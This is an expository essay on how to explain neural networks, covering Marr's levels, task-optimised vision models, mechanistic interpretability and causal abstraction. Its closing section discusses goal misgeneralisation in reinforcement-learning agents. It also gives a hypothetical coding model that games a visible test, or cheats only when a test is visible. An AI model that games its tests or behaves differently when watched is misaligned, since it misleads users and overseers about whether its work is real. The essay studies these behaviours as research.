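On their view, people understand a system when they grasp how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. Sometimes a short formula is enough. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles. A formula called the Gabor wavelet roughly describes the pattern to which each neuron responds best. Leaving out its imaginary part, it is

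g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2) × cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ))

The cosine produces light and dark stripes, and the first factor makes them fade with distance from the centre. A larger f makes the stripes narrower, and changing θ rotates them. Anyone can work this out from the formula without running a model. The weights of a deep network may not follow any formula this short, and Cao and Yamins see no good reason to expect one for a brain either.

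The alternative is to ask what the system had to achieve and what it had to work with. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to transmit natural images accurately while keeping its total activity low. The network developed striped patterns similar to those of V1, which the researchers had not built in. The brain may have such patterns because it faces the same two demands.

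Cao and Yamins generalise this approach. They explain a system's features by showing that there were few alternatives. They specify an objective, an architecture and a learning rule, and picture all possible settings of the weights as a landscape in which height represents performance. If every good setting lies close to a single peak, any system that does the task well must have roughly the features found there, but if there are many distant peaks, a particular system's features depend mostly on chance events in its history.

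They expect harder tasks to leave fewer alternatives, and call this the contravariance principle. Task A is harder than task B, on their definition, if every solution to A also solves B. With S(A) for the set of solutions to A, this means

S(A) ⊆ S(B)

so A cannot have more solutions than B. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories allows far fewer networks than telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Cao and Yamins therefore advise researchers to begin with a difficult, realistic task, because a simplified one may have many solutions that are unlike each other. By this reasoning, modular addition is a risky choice for learning about larger models. They add that keeping the network small can provide some of the constraint that an easy task lacks.

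The definition guarantees that a harder task has no more solutions than an easier one, but not that its solutions are more alike. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 on some scale, and a harder task rules out all of them except 0 and 10. The number of solutions falls from eleven to two, but the average distance between two different solutions rises from 4 to 10. Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology and do not claim that any task has a unique solution, so whether the solutions to a hard task are alike remains a question for experiments.

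Where such an explanation succeeds, it makes the details of selection less important. If a task has only one workable solution, then natural selection, gradient descent and an engineer would all have to arrive at it, and the task explains most of why the system has that solution. Marr's computational level could accommodate this by adding the premise from rational analysis that the system has adapted to its task. A selection level explains more where several solutions were available and training favoured one, as weight decay seems to have favoured the trigonometric procedure over memorised answers.

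Cao and Yamins acknowledge cases that their approach cannot explain. A species may have a structure because of limits on how its embryos can develop, even though other structures would have worked as well. Or a task may have several solutions, only one of which happened to arise. They say that if the outcome was simply an accident, there is no "why" to discover. Their method assumes that selection favoured the features under study, which leaves it open to the objection that some of them are by-products.

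### Predicting neurons from a task

Their main evidence comes from the ventral stream, the series of brain areas, from V1 through V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) optimised layered networks to categorise objects in images, without using brain recordings. They then compared the networks' activations with the responses of neurons to the same images. Layers near the top of the network predicted responses in IT well, and intermediate layers predicted responses in V4 well. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told the news site The Transmitter that such a similarity "so did not have to be".

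The comparison involves a fitting step, because nobody knows in advance which units of a network go with which neuron. For each neuron, researchers look for numbers w₁, w₂ and so on that make

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + constant

come close to the measured response on some of the images, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations in one layer. They then test the prediction on the remaining images.

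*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* applies a similar procedure to another network trained to classify objects. With the best-fitting layer for each area, and after a correction for noise in the recordings, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.95 in V4 and 0.88 in IT. Squaring these correlations gives the share of non-noise variance predicted, about 90% in V4 and 77% in IT. The fits were uneven, with standard deviations of 0.30 in V4 and 0.16 in IT.

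Cao and Yamins report that untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area all predicted the neurons less well. These controls matter because a flexible enough fit might succeed with almost any network. Cao and Yamins compare the result with the X-ray photographs of DNA, whose pattern of spots would have been very unlikely if the molecule's structure had differed much from the proposed one.

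As a control that bears directly on Marr's levels, Yamins and colleagues tested ideal-observer models, which have perfect information about each object's category. These models solve the task completely, but they predicted IT neurons less well than the networks, which had to work from pixels. The correct answers alone therefore do not account for the responses in IT. The limits on how a system can reach those answers also seem to matter.

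Yamins's laboratory also selected some networks for categorising objects and others for predicting IT. The best categorisers predicted IT as well as the networks selected for that purpose, but the best IT predictors did not categorise objects as well as the networks selected for categorising. The deep networks also describe V1 more accurately than the Gabor wavelets or Olshausen and Field's model do. Cao and Yamins infer that V1 is best understood as the first stage of a system that has to recognise objects at later stages, although this account is harder to grasp than a one-line formula.

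Later comparisons make it less clear how much the task contributes. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones. If that figure is a ratio, the untrained networks, which had random weights, already accounted for nearly two-thirds as much variance as the trained ones. Fitting the models to the brain data then improved the match by another 124%, which suggests training had not given the features the relative importance they have in the brain.

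Networks can also learn from brain scans directly. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* finds that such networks rival task-trained ones at predicting activity in several specialised areas, including those for faces and bodies. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) finds that networks trained to predict activity in areas V1 to V4 can learn representations that do not follow the order of the areas. These results show that we cannot identify the task responsible from accurate prediction alone. They don't refute the explanation by task, because brain activity already reflects whatever shaped the brain.

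Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, describe another difficulty, a result that counts against a simple pairing of network layers with brain areas. Sexton and Love (2022) fed recorded brain activity into a network in place of its own activations. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when mapped to a high layer. Colaço and colleagues regard this as an objection to one claim about what the networks and the brain share, not to using networks as explanations in general. They also point out that modellers often attribute a network's processing, but not its training, to the brain. A constraint-based explanation can allow this if the task has few solutions, but if it has many, the difference in training could matter a great deal.

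### Training on other tasks

If a feature exists because of a task, networks trained on that task should develop it, and otherwise similar networks trained on something else should lack it. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, ask when networks optimised for a task come to share the behaviour and neural characteristics of people who perform it. They argue that these comparisons have helped to explain both vision and hearing.

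*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* applies this kind of test to the order of the visual areas. For most training tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher in the network than the layer that best predicted V1, as the anatomy of the brain would suggest. But the same layer best predicted both areas in networks trained to find edges in flat images, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, and in an untrained network with the same architecture. So the architecture alone does not produce this order, and some kinds of training do not produce it either.

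The method can also compare rival proposals about what a brain area is for. The dorsal stream, a second series of visual areas, includes areas that respond to motion. *STSBench* reports that Mineault and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise actions with networks trained to estimate their own movement through a scene, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for the second task. This conclusion depends on which tasks were compared, since an untested task might have done better. It also assumes that the networks did not differ in other ways that affect how well they match the dorsal stream.

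Such evidence applies to brains by analogy, because researchers cannot rerun evolution with a different task. They can, however, change an artificial network's training set-up and train it again, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Cao and Yamins see this as a major advantage over evolutionary biology, where most selection happened in the distant past. The result can still depend on details of the set-up, as in the dispute over networks that develop grid cells, which are units that respond at regularly spaced locations.

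### Selection theorems

Retraining shows what selection favours in one kind of network at a time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed looking for more general results, which he calls selection theorems. A selection theorem would state what internal structure selection produces across a broad class of systems and environments. In outline:

If selection favours systems of type A that perform well in environments of type E, the resulting systems will have structure S.

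A simple calculation shows that an ideal text predictor reproduces the frequencies in its data. This is a small result about what a training objective favours, but it concerns only the outputs. Wentworth's theorems would have to cover what is inside the system, such as a summary of some part of the world or, more ambitiously, a model of the system itself.

He wants them mainly for interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of networks do. Researchers have to repeat much of this work for every new network, and even more of it when the architecture changes. Suppose they find that a circuit in an image network acts as a filter. With suitable theorems, they could work backwards to the feature of the environment that selected for the filter, and then forwards to the corresponding circuit in a different network trained on similar data. The plan relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis,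 the conjecture that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn approximately the same internal summaries.

Researchers could also search two networks directly for matching structures, but in general this is computationally intractable. A possible shortcut is to show both networks the same images and pair up the units that respond alike. This may fail when a network stores information in combinations of units, because researchers would then need to know which combinations to compare. Wentworth expects researchers to be able to use the theorems to work out what to look for.

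For the backward step, from structure to environment, researchers would need to add a theorem to the outline above that excludes other possible sources of the structure. Even if environments of type E always produce structure S, a network with structure S may have come from another type of environment. For instance, sine waves in a network's weights might come from modular addition or from another task with a repeating cycle.

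They would also need a precise description of the structure in the environment, and discovering that structure is a large part of what people use neural networks for. Wentworth agrees that this calls for a theory of its own, and when he set out the plan he said that the theorems were still missing. He suggested making progress through experiments that vary the environment and measure how the structure inside the network responds. In his view, a structure that does not recur is probably an accident of one network and unlikely to help with future ones. It could still matter to anyone who has to predict what that network will do.

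## The views that need only the training recipe or only the mechanism

Poggio kept all of Marr's levels and added learning to them. Other researchers think one kind of explanation is enough, but they disagree about whether it should describe the training recipe or the mechanism inside the finished network.

### Why a trained network may have no short description

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand the code well enough to teach it, but nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog except by listing its weights and operations. In their experience, understanding requires a compact description, and they doubt that a network as versatile as a person could have one.

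They compare two games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows just three rules never loses. Go has no known set of rules like this. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 plausible choices at each, there are

100^800 = 10^1600

possible games, and a principle that rules out half of them still leaves 5 × 10^1599. Lillicrap and Kording think that perfect play would take an unknown but very large number of rules, and that any short list would omit a lot that matters.

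They expect networks that recognise images to resemble Go, because many facts about the world don't follow from any general principle. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. To match that knowledge, a network has to store such facts one by one. Researchers have tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they can't easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't understand the shrunken networks either.

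The architecture, loss and learning rule fit into a few equations, but the data do not. Lillicrap and Kording say that researchers can only point to a data set, because someone who heard a description of every image and label would still not grasp the whole. The training recipe is therefore short partly because it names the data, its largest part, instead of describing them. This makes no difference for modular addition, where one line describes the whole data set, but for a language model it means that much of what shaped the network is as hard to understand as the network itself.

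Many neuroscientists hope for a description between the recipe and the weights, much as temperature and pressure summarise a gas without tracking its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Such summaries exist in special cases. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. But that network is linear, which makes it far simpler than one that recognises objects.

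Lillicrap and Kording concede that researchers may one day understand trained networks. They suggest that a good enough vocabulary for describing a network would let someone write the network directly, without training it. The trigonometric description of modular addition is probably good enough, since it specifies which waves the weights need to contain.

### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, go further and argue that looking for simple rules inside a network is often a mistake. They say that brains and artificial networks both adjust a vast number of connections to fit a vast number of examples, then handle new cases by how close they are to old ones. They call this direct fit, and it is like drawing a smooth line through the points on a graph without knowing the formula that produced them.

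To demonstrate this, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. The network accurately predicted new points in that range but failed outside it, where the sine formula still works. They then trained the same network on an arbitrary curve with no formula behind it, with x between −15 and 15, and it predicted new points on that curve too. They conclude that when a network appears to have learned a rule, the rule is a property of the data and arises incidentally from the fitting.

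This is plausible for the sine wave, but modular addition is a counterexample to the general claim. The unseen pairs lay within the range of the network's training data, so Hasson and colleagues could count its success on them as interpolation. But the network relied on its sines and cosines, and deleting them ruined its performance.

Hasson and colleagues call large networks "glass boxes", since engineers choose the architecture, learning rule, objective and training data and can inspect every weight. They are replying to the common criticism that these networks are black boxes. They borrow Richards and colleagues' (2019) idea that a network's architecture, learning rule and objective make it understandable.

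This list of components omits the data, although an experiment that Hasson and colleagues describe shows how much the data matter. Researchers trained the same network twice on the same images, with the same learning rule and objective. The network learned to label new images when the training labels were correct, but when they were shuffled, it memorised the training set and could not label new images. Only the data differed, so the three components cannot explain why the network generalised in only one case. Hasson and colleagues recognise the role of data elsewhere in the paper, where they include a structured world and dense sampling of it among the conditions for direct fit.

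### What the recipe does not predict

An obvious objection is that knowing the recipe isn't enough to predict what a particular network will do with a particular input. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a network that learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying texts. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. The training task also helps explain the mistake, since captions presumably often repeat words visible in the picture, but this is much easier to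 see afterwards.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument suggests the reply that if simplified versions of a complex system perform badly, a short account of the mechanism will also be wrong about many inputs. They add that the recipe is useful for predicting what happens when engineers change the training. Hasson and colleagues give the example of FaceNet, a face-recognition network that learned from 200 million images of 8 million people. They say that the same network would recognise East Asian faces poorly if engineers left such faces out of its training data.

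They also compare their position with the theory of evolution. Biologists cannot predict which species will exist in a million years, but nobody concludes that they don't understand evolution. This comparison supports the recipe view less than it might seem to, because biologists also study how hearts pump and lungs absorb oxygen, and evolutionary theory has not replaced that work. The prediction about faces also concerns a whole class of inputs that someone had already thought of. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport using a network with CLIP's weakness to scan for weapons. There, the dangerous inputs may be ones that nobody thought to test.

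### How a capacity came about and how it works

Philosophers of science distinguish etiological explanations, which describe the earlier causes of something, from constitutive explanations, which describe its present parts and how they work together. An etiological explanation of why a car can brake might describe the factory that built it, while a constitutive one would describe the pedal, brake fluid and pads. For the modular-addition network, an etiological explanation describes the training recipe and a constitutive one describes the trigonometric procedure.

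Mechanists are philosophers who hold that explaining a capacity means describing the mechanism responsible for it. They have two reasons for thinking that only a constitutive explanation does this. First, a capacity is what a system can do now, which depends on its present parts, whatever their history. If someone typed the weights of the modular-addition network into another computer, the copy would add equally well without any training of its own. Second, training affects the output only through the weights, so anyone who knows the weights and the input can calculate the output, and facts about the training add nothing to the calculation. Mechanists can still accept an etiological explanation as an answer to a different question, how the system came to have these parts.

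These reasons are convincing for a single network and a single sum, but less convincing for patterns across networks. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their training from other random starting weights, the trigonometric procedure appeared again. The weights of each network explain how that network adds, but explaining why the procedure recurred requires facts about the training the networks shared.

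Kästner and Crook apply the mechanist view to AI. They want to explain the organisation that a network acquires in training, rather than the architecture that programmers specified, and they recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons into families, and traced their connections back towards the input. In this way they found a curve detector that spans five early layers and has about 50,000 weights. In it, neurons that respond to small stripes feed into neurons that respond to lines and slight curves, which feed into neurons that respond to full curves.

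The team also tested the neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, to check that they were not responding only to particular curved objects. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Lillicrap and Kording thought a good description should make this possible, although the researcher did it for only one part of a network. Even they expected short descriptions to work for simple features of the world, and curves may be among these.

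This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by four requirements on its explanations. They must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, describe an unbroken chain of causes, and be open to refutation. The paper contrasts them with "telic" explanations, which refer to a purpose, for example that the heart is for pumping blood.

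Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer, which they call explanatory faithfulness. A table of correct sums predicts every answer of the modular-addition network but fails this requirement. The requirement also does more than the other four to exclude explanations that cite training. Gradient descent is an unbroken chain of causes, so an explanation that cites it need not refer to any purpose. But such an explanation doesn't describe the steps from input to output in the finished network.

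The requirement that explanations refer to real things is harder to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that Varma and colleagues' (2023) explanation of grokking, which relies on the efficiency of competing circuits, does not meet this requirement because the efficiency measure is hypothetical. Nanda and colleagues give a similar explanation based on weight decay, but researchers can measure the size of weights, so there is less reason to treat this explanation as merely a convenient way of thinking.

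The programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand everything, or at least most of what is important, about how such systems behave. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory optimism. They offer no argument for it and invite others to prove or refute it. Lillicrap and Kording expect something closer to the opposite, but they have no proof either and suggest looking for one.

### When an algorithm matches a network

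Mechanists need to be able to tell whether a network really uses a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their answer on interventions, which means changing something inside a system and seeing what follows. Roughly speaking, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. For every permitted intervention,

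translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

Their example comes from a psychological test that chimpanzees can pass. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". Two circles and two squares get the answer yes, and so do a circle with a star and a square with a moon, because neither pair matches. Two circles and a square with a moon get the answer no. An algorithm for this task has three steps:

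- B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 (yes) if B₁ equals B₂, and 0 (no) otherwise.

A small network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues describe, can do the same for four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

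Write p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. The later layers compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

where 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. If both pairs match, y is 0. If neither does, the second term is 0 − 1.98, so y is again 0. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

The proposed translation pairs B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and B₂ with h₃ and h₄. Each step has the value 1 when its two units are equal. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, the second pair doesn't match, so h₄ is 1, y is 0.01 and the answer is no. Replacing h₃ and h₄ with the values they would have if the second pair were 0, 0 makes both of them 0, so y becomes 0 and the answer changes to yes. The corresponding change to the algorithm, setting B₂ to 1, also changes its answer to yes. The real inputs still contain a pair that doesn't match, so the network's answer must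 depend on h₃ and h₄ in the way that the algorithm's answer depends on B₂. A network that looked up its answers in a table of all sixteen inputs could give the same outputs without anything corresponding to B₂.

Trained networks are usually less tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the matching task did not fit this algorithm when they treated groups of its units as the algorithm's variables. It did fit after they rotated the activation space, which means they defined new variables as weighted sums of the units' activations.

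Rotation is a modest change, but more elaborate recoding can make the test too easy to pass. A circuit might compute B₁ and then compute C from all four inputs in a single step, without ever computing B₂. But B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and C are equal, so someone can recode the circuit's variables to include it. With complicated enough interventions, the circuit then counts as running the three-step algorithm. Whether a network has a given mechanism therefore depends partly on which recodings researchers allow.

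### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

Even without elaborate recoding, one network may pass the tests for several mechanisms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. This problem differs from that of different networks solving the same task in different ways, because here the competing explanations are of the same network.

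They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers then explained the network by two common methods:

- They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR when everything else is deleted, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation consistent with its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, which makes about 45,500 in total.
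- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for activations that responded to interventions as the steps of the algorithm did. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and selecting for the fewest parts did not narrow the explanations to one either. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

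These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they count the same algorithm more than once when it is located in different units. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few cases to account for. The experiments show that the usual tests cannot guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show that language models have the problem to the same degree. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to explain why.

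The training recipe is consistent with every explanation of the XOR network, because they all describe the same weights, which came from the same training. Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, with the number falling as functions were added, up to about four. Training on more functions is therefore a way to produce networks with fewer explanations, but it does not identify the right explanation of a network that already exists.

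The recipe could still make some explanations more probable than others if experience showed that a certain kind of training usually produces a certain mechanism. Saved copies of the network from earlier in training might also help. They could show that a proposed step formed long after the network could do the task, which would make the step unlikely to explain how the network first did it. Méloux and colleagues expect training dynamics to reduce the number of possible explanations but probably not to solve the problem entirely.

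Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless maintain that each network has a single ideal explanation. Their layer-by-layer standard is stricter than matching outputs, and Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter standards may help, such as one that requires a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. The full list of weights and operations would meet any such standard, but it would be no easier to understand than the network. The alternative is to accept several explanations if each lets people predict and control the network. This may be enough for an engineer, but it weakens the claim that the mechanism explains how the network really works.

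In more recent work, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without first choosing an explanation of how they work. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of the network it came from than to those of the other network. If the two networks share a mechanism, neither should be consistently closer. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the activations do not distinguish the two networks.

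Sun and Toneva first wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count the numbers in it. Using 100 networks for each procedure, they got an average score of 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. They then gave language models sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits for this. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

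If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works in the same way. For the language models, however, Sun and Toneva needed to know the circuit in advance to decide which components to alter. If a network has many valid circuits, as Méloux and colleagues found, the score might depend on which one the researchers use.

### Whether Marr's levels are useful at all

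All these views can be compared with Marr's scheme, but some neuroscientists doubt the scheme is worth keeping. At a meeting in Cambridge about Marr's legacy, Máté Lengyel defended the three levels and Jonathan Pillow opposed them, and *The Journal of Physiology* published both sides. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, Pillow (2024) says he taught the levels for years before he changed his mind, and he makes three main criticisms.

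Marr favoured the computational level and wanted research to begin there. Pillow accepts that this has worked for easy problems. In 1948, long before anyone had found the relevant circuits, Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. But it is hard even to state what the brain computes when it recognises an object, and computer systems trained on large data sets have overtaken those based on Marr's ideas. The networks that multiply give Marr more support, since researchers understood their weights only by starting from the task.

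Pillow also argues that the levels are hard to separate in a brain or a trained network, because the architecture and learning rule often determine what the system can compute. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the computational level before looking at the other levels, but less of a problem for Marr's more cautious claim that the levels are loosely coupled.

Pillow's remaining criticism is that the levels classify research arbitrarily. His example is recurrent neural networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and which neuroscientists use as models of the brain. They could be placed at any of the three levels. He also points out that other authors have proposed different numbers of levels, and counts seven in Poggio's revision. Poggio's list has five, because it treats wetware, hardware, and circuits and components as a single level, but Pillow is still right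 that the number varies. But if the levels are kinds of question, as McClamrock proposed, a recurrent network doesn't have to belong to one of them, since people can ask all three questions about it.

Pillow wants neuroscientists to stop using the levels as the default, but not to abandon them completely. He finds it more useful to distinguish normative models, which are built to do a task as well as possible, from descriptive models, which are built to capture the patterns in a set of measurements. By this distinction, the networks that Yamins and colleagues trained to categorise objects are roughly normative, while the networks that St-Yves and colleagues trained to predict brain activity are descriptive. The distinction depends on the training objective, so two networks with the same architecture could fall on opposite sides of it.

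## Whether the task a network was trained on is the function it computes

Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level, where Marr put the function that a system computes. Placing both at the same level causes no problems if training always produces a network that does what the objective rewards. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that researchers fail to predict many capabilities of language models from the objective, data and architecture alone. They also observe that people easily assume a network does what the objective rewards, because people specify the loss and so tend to think they know what problem a language model solves.

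### Three senses of what a network is for

Someone who says what a network is "for" may have any of three things in mind:

- the optimal behaviour, which would score best on the training objective in the training environment
- the learned function, which the network in fact computes on every possible input
- the users' task, which is what people want the network to do for them

Suppose engineers reward a model whenever a program it writes passes one visible test. The users' task is to get programs that work. A program that just returns the answer to that test earns full reward, so the objective rewards this kind of cheating as much as honest work. The model might learn to cheat, to write working programs, or to cheat only when a test is visible.

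The difference between the objective and the users' task is called reward misspecification, and engineers can in principle remove it by writing a better objective. The argument about levels depends on the other difference, between the optimal behaviour and the learned function, which can remain even if the objective is exactly right.

### Two cues that always agree

A very small classifier is enough to produce this gap. It has to predict a label, +1 or −1, from two cues that are also +1 or −1. In the training data both cues always equal the label. The classifier computes

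score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

probability of label +1 = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

where x₁ and x₂ are the cues and w₁ and w₂ the weights. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With weights of 2 and 0, a positive example scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. The same holds for any weights that add up to 2, because the cues never differ.

| Weights | Training loss | Probability of +1 when the first cue is +1 and the second −1 |
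|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.127 | 0.88 |
| 0, 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 1, 1 | 0.127 | 0.50 |

Larger weights would lower the loss further, but the same tie exists at every value of the loss, and gradient descent does not break it. The slopes for the two weights are always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays the same. For example, training that starts from 0 and 0 passes through 1 and 1, while training that starts from 1 and −1 passes through 2 and 0. The answer to conflicting cues depends only on that difference, so the starting weights determine that answer, however long training lasts.

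Suppose the second cue is three times as large, at +3 or −3. The slope for a weight is proportional to the size of its cue, so from a start at zero the second weight grows three times as fast. It also multiplies a cue three times as large, so the second cue contributes nine times as much to the score as the first, or nine tenths of the total. At weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the contributions are 0.2 and 1.8, and the training loss is again 0.127. If the cues conflict, with the first at +1 and the second at −3, the score is −1.6 and the probability of +1 is 0.17. Further training makes the classifier more confident without giving it any more evidence. When a positive example scores 5, the loss is 0.007 and the probability of +1 on the conflicting cues is 0.02.

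The environment explains why the training data do not determine which cue matters, since no example penalises reliance on one of them. The objective explains why the weights grow in a direction that gets the labels right. The inductive bias of gradient descent from zero explains why the second cue gets nine tenths of the score rather than half or all of it. A learning rule that used only the sign of each slope, and so moved both weights by the same amount, would reach the same loss with both weights at 0.5. The second cue would then supply three quarters of the score, and the probability on conflicting cues would be 0.27.

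Changing the loss can make the objective settle a choice that was previously left to inductive bias. If the cues are the same size and the engineers add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss, the objective favours equal weights, because the sum is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but 4 for weights of 2 and 0.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the same ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training a network to play CoinRun. In this simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The network chose the agent's moves from the pixels on the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for the coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so memorising a sequence of moves does not work. In training, the coin was always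 at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what earned it reward. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes:

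p_agent(path) = sum over reward functions R of p(path | R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = sum over fixed rules d of p(path | d) × prior(d)

Here p_agent is the probability of the agent's behaviour if it is pursuing some reward, and p_device is the probability if it is following a rule with no goal. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment while p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device. In a small grid world, the negative logarithms of p_agent and p_device were 14.1 and 30 for a path that led to the goal's old position, which clearly favours the explanation by a goal. For an agent that simply got stuck, they were 72 and 69. A "goal" in this sense summarises behaviour, and the agent need not represent it anywhere in its weights.

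Small changes to the training environment had a large effect on the agent's behavior. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and that agent could then find coins anywhere. Some proxies persist through larger changes. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

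In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The training objective did not favour colour over shape, so the preference presumably reflects inductive bias, much like the preference for the larger cue. Whether it counts as a mistake depends on whether the users' task was to find lines or yellow things.

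The CoinRun agent was trained with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the two learned different things. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, but the actor and critic also have different losses, which may be part of the reason.

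A network can learn to pursue a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In a game where an agent earned reward by opening chests with keys, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. The scarcity of keys in training explains this habit well, even though the habit no longer helps the agent earn reward.

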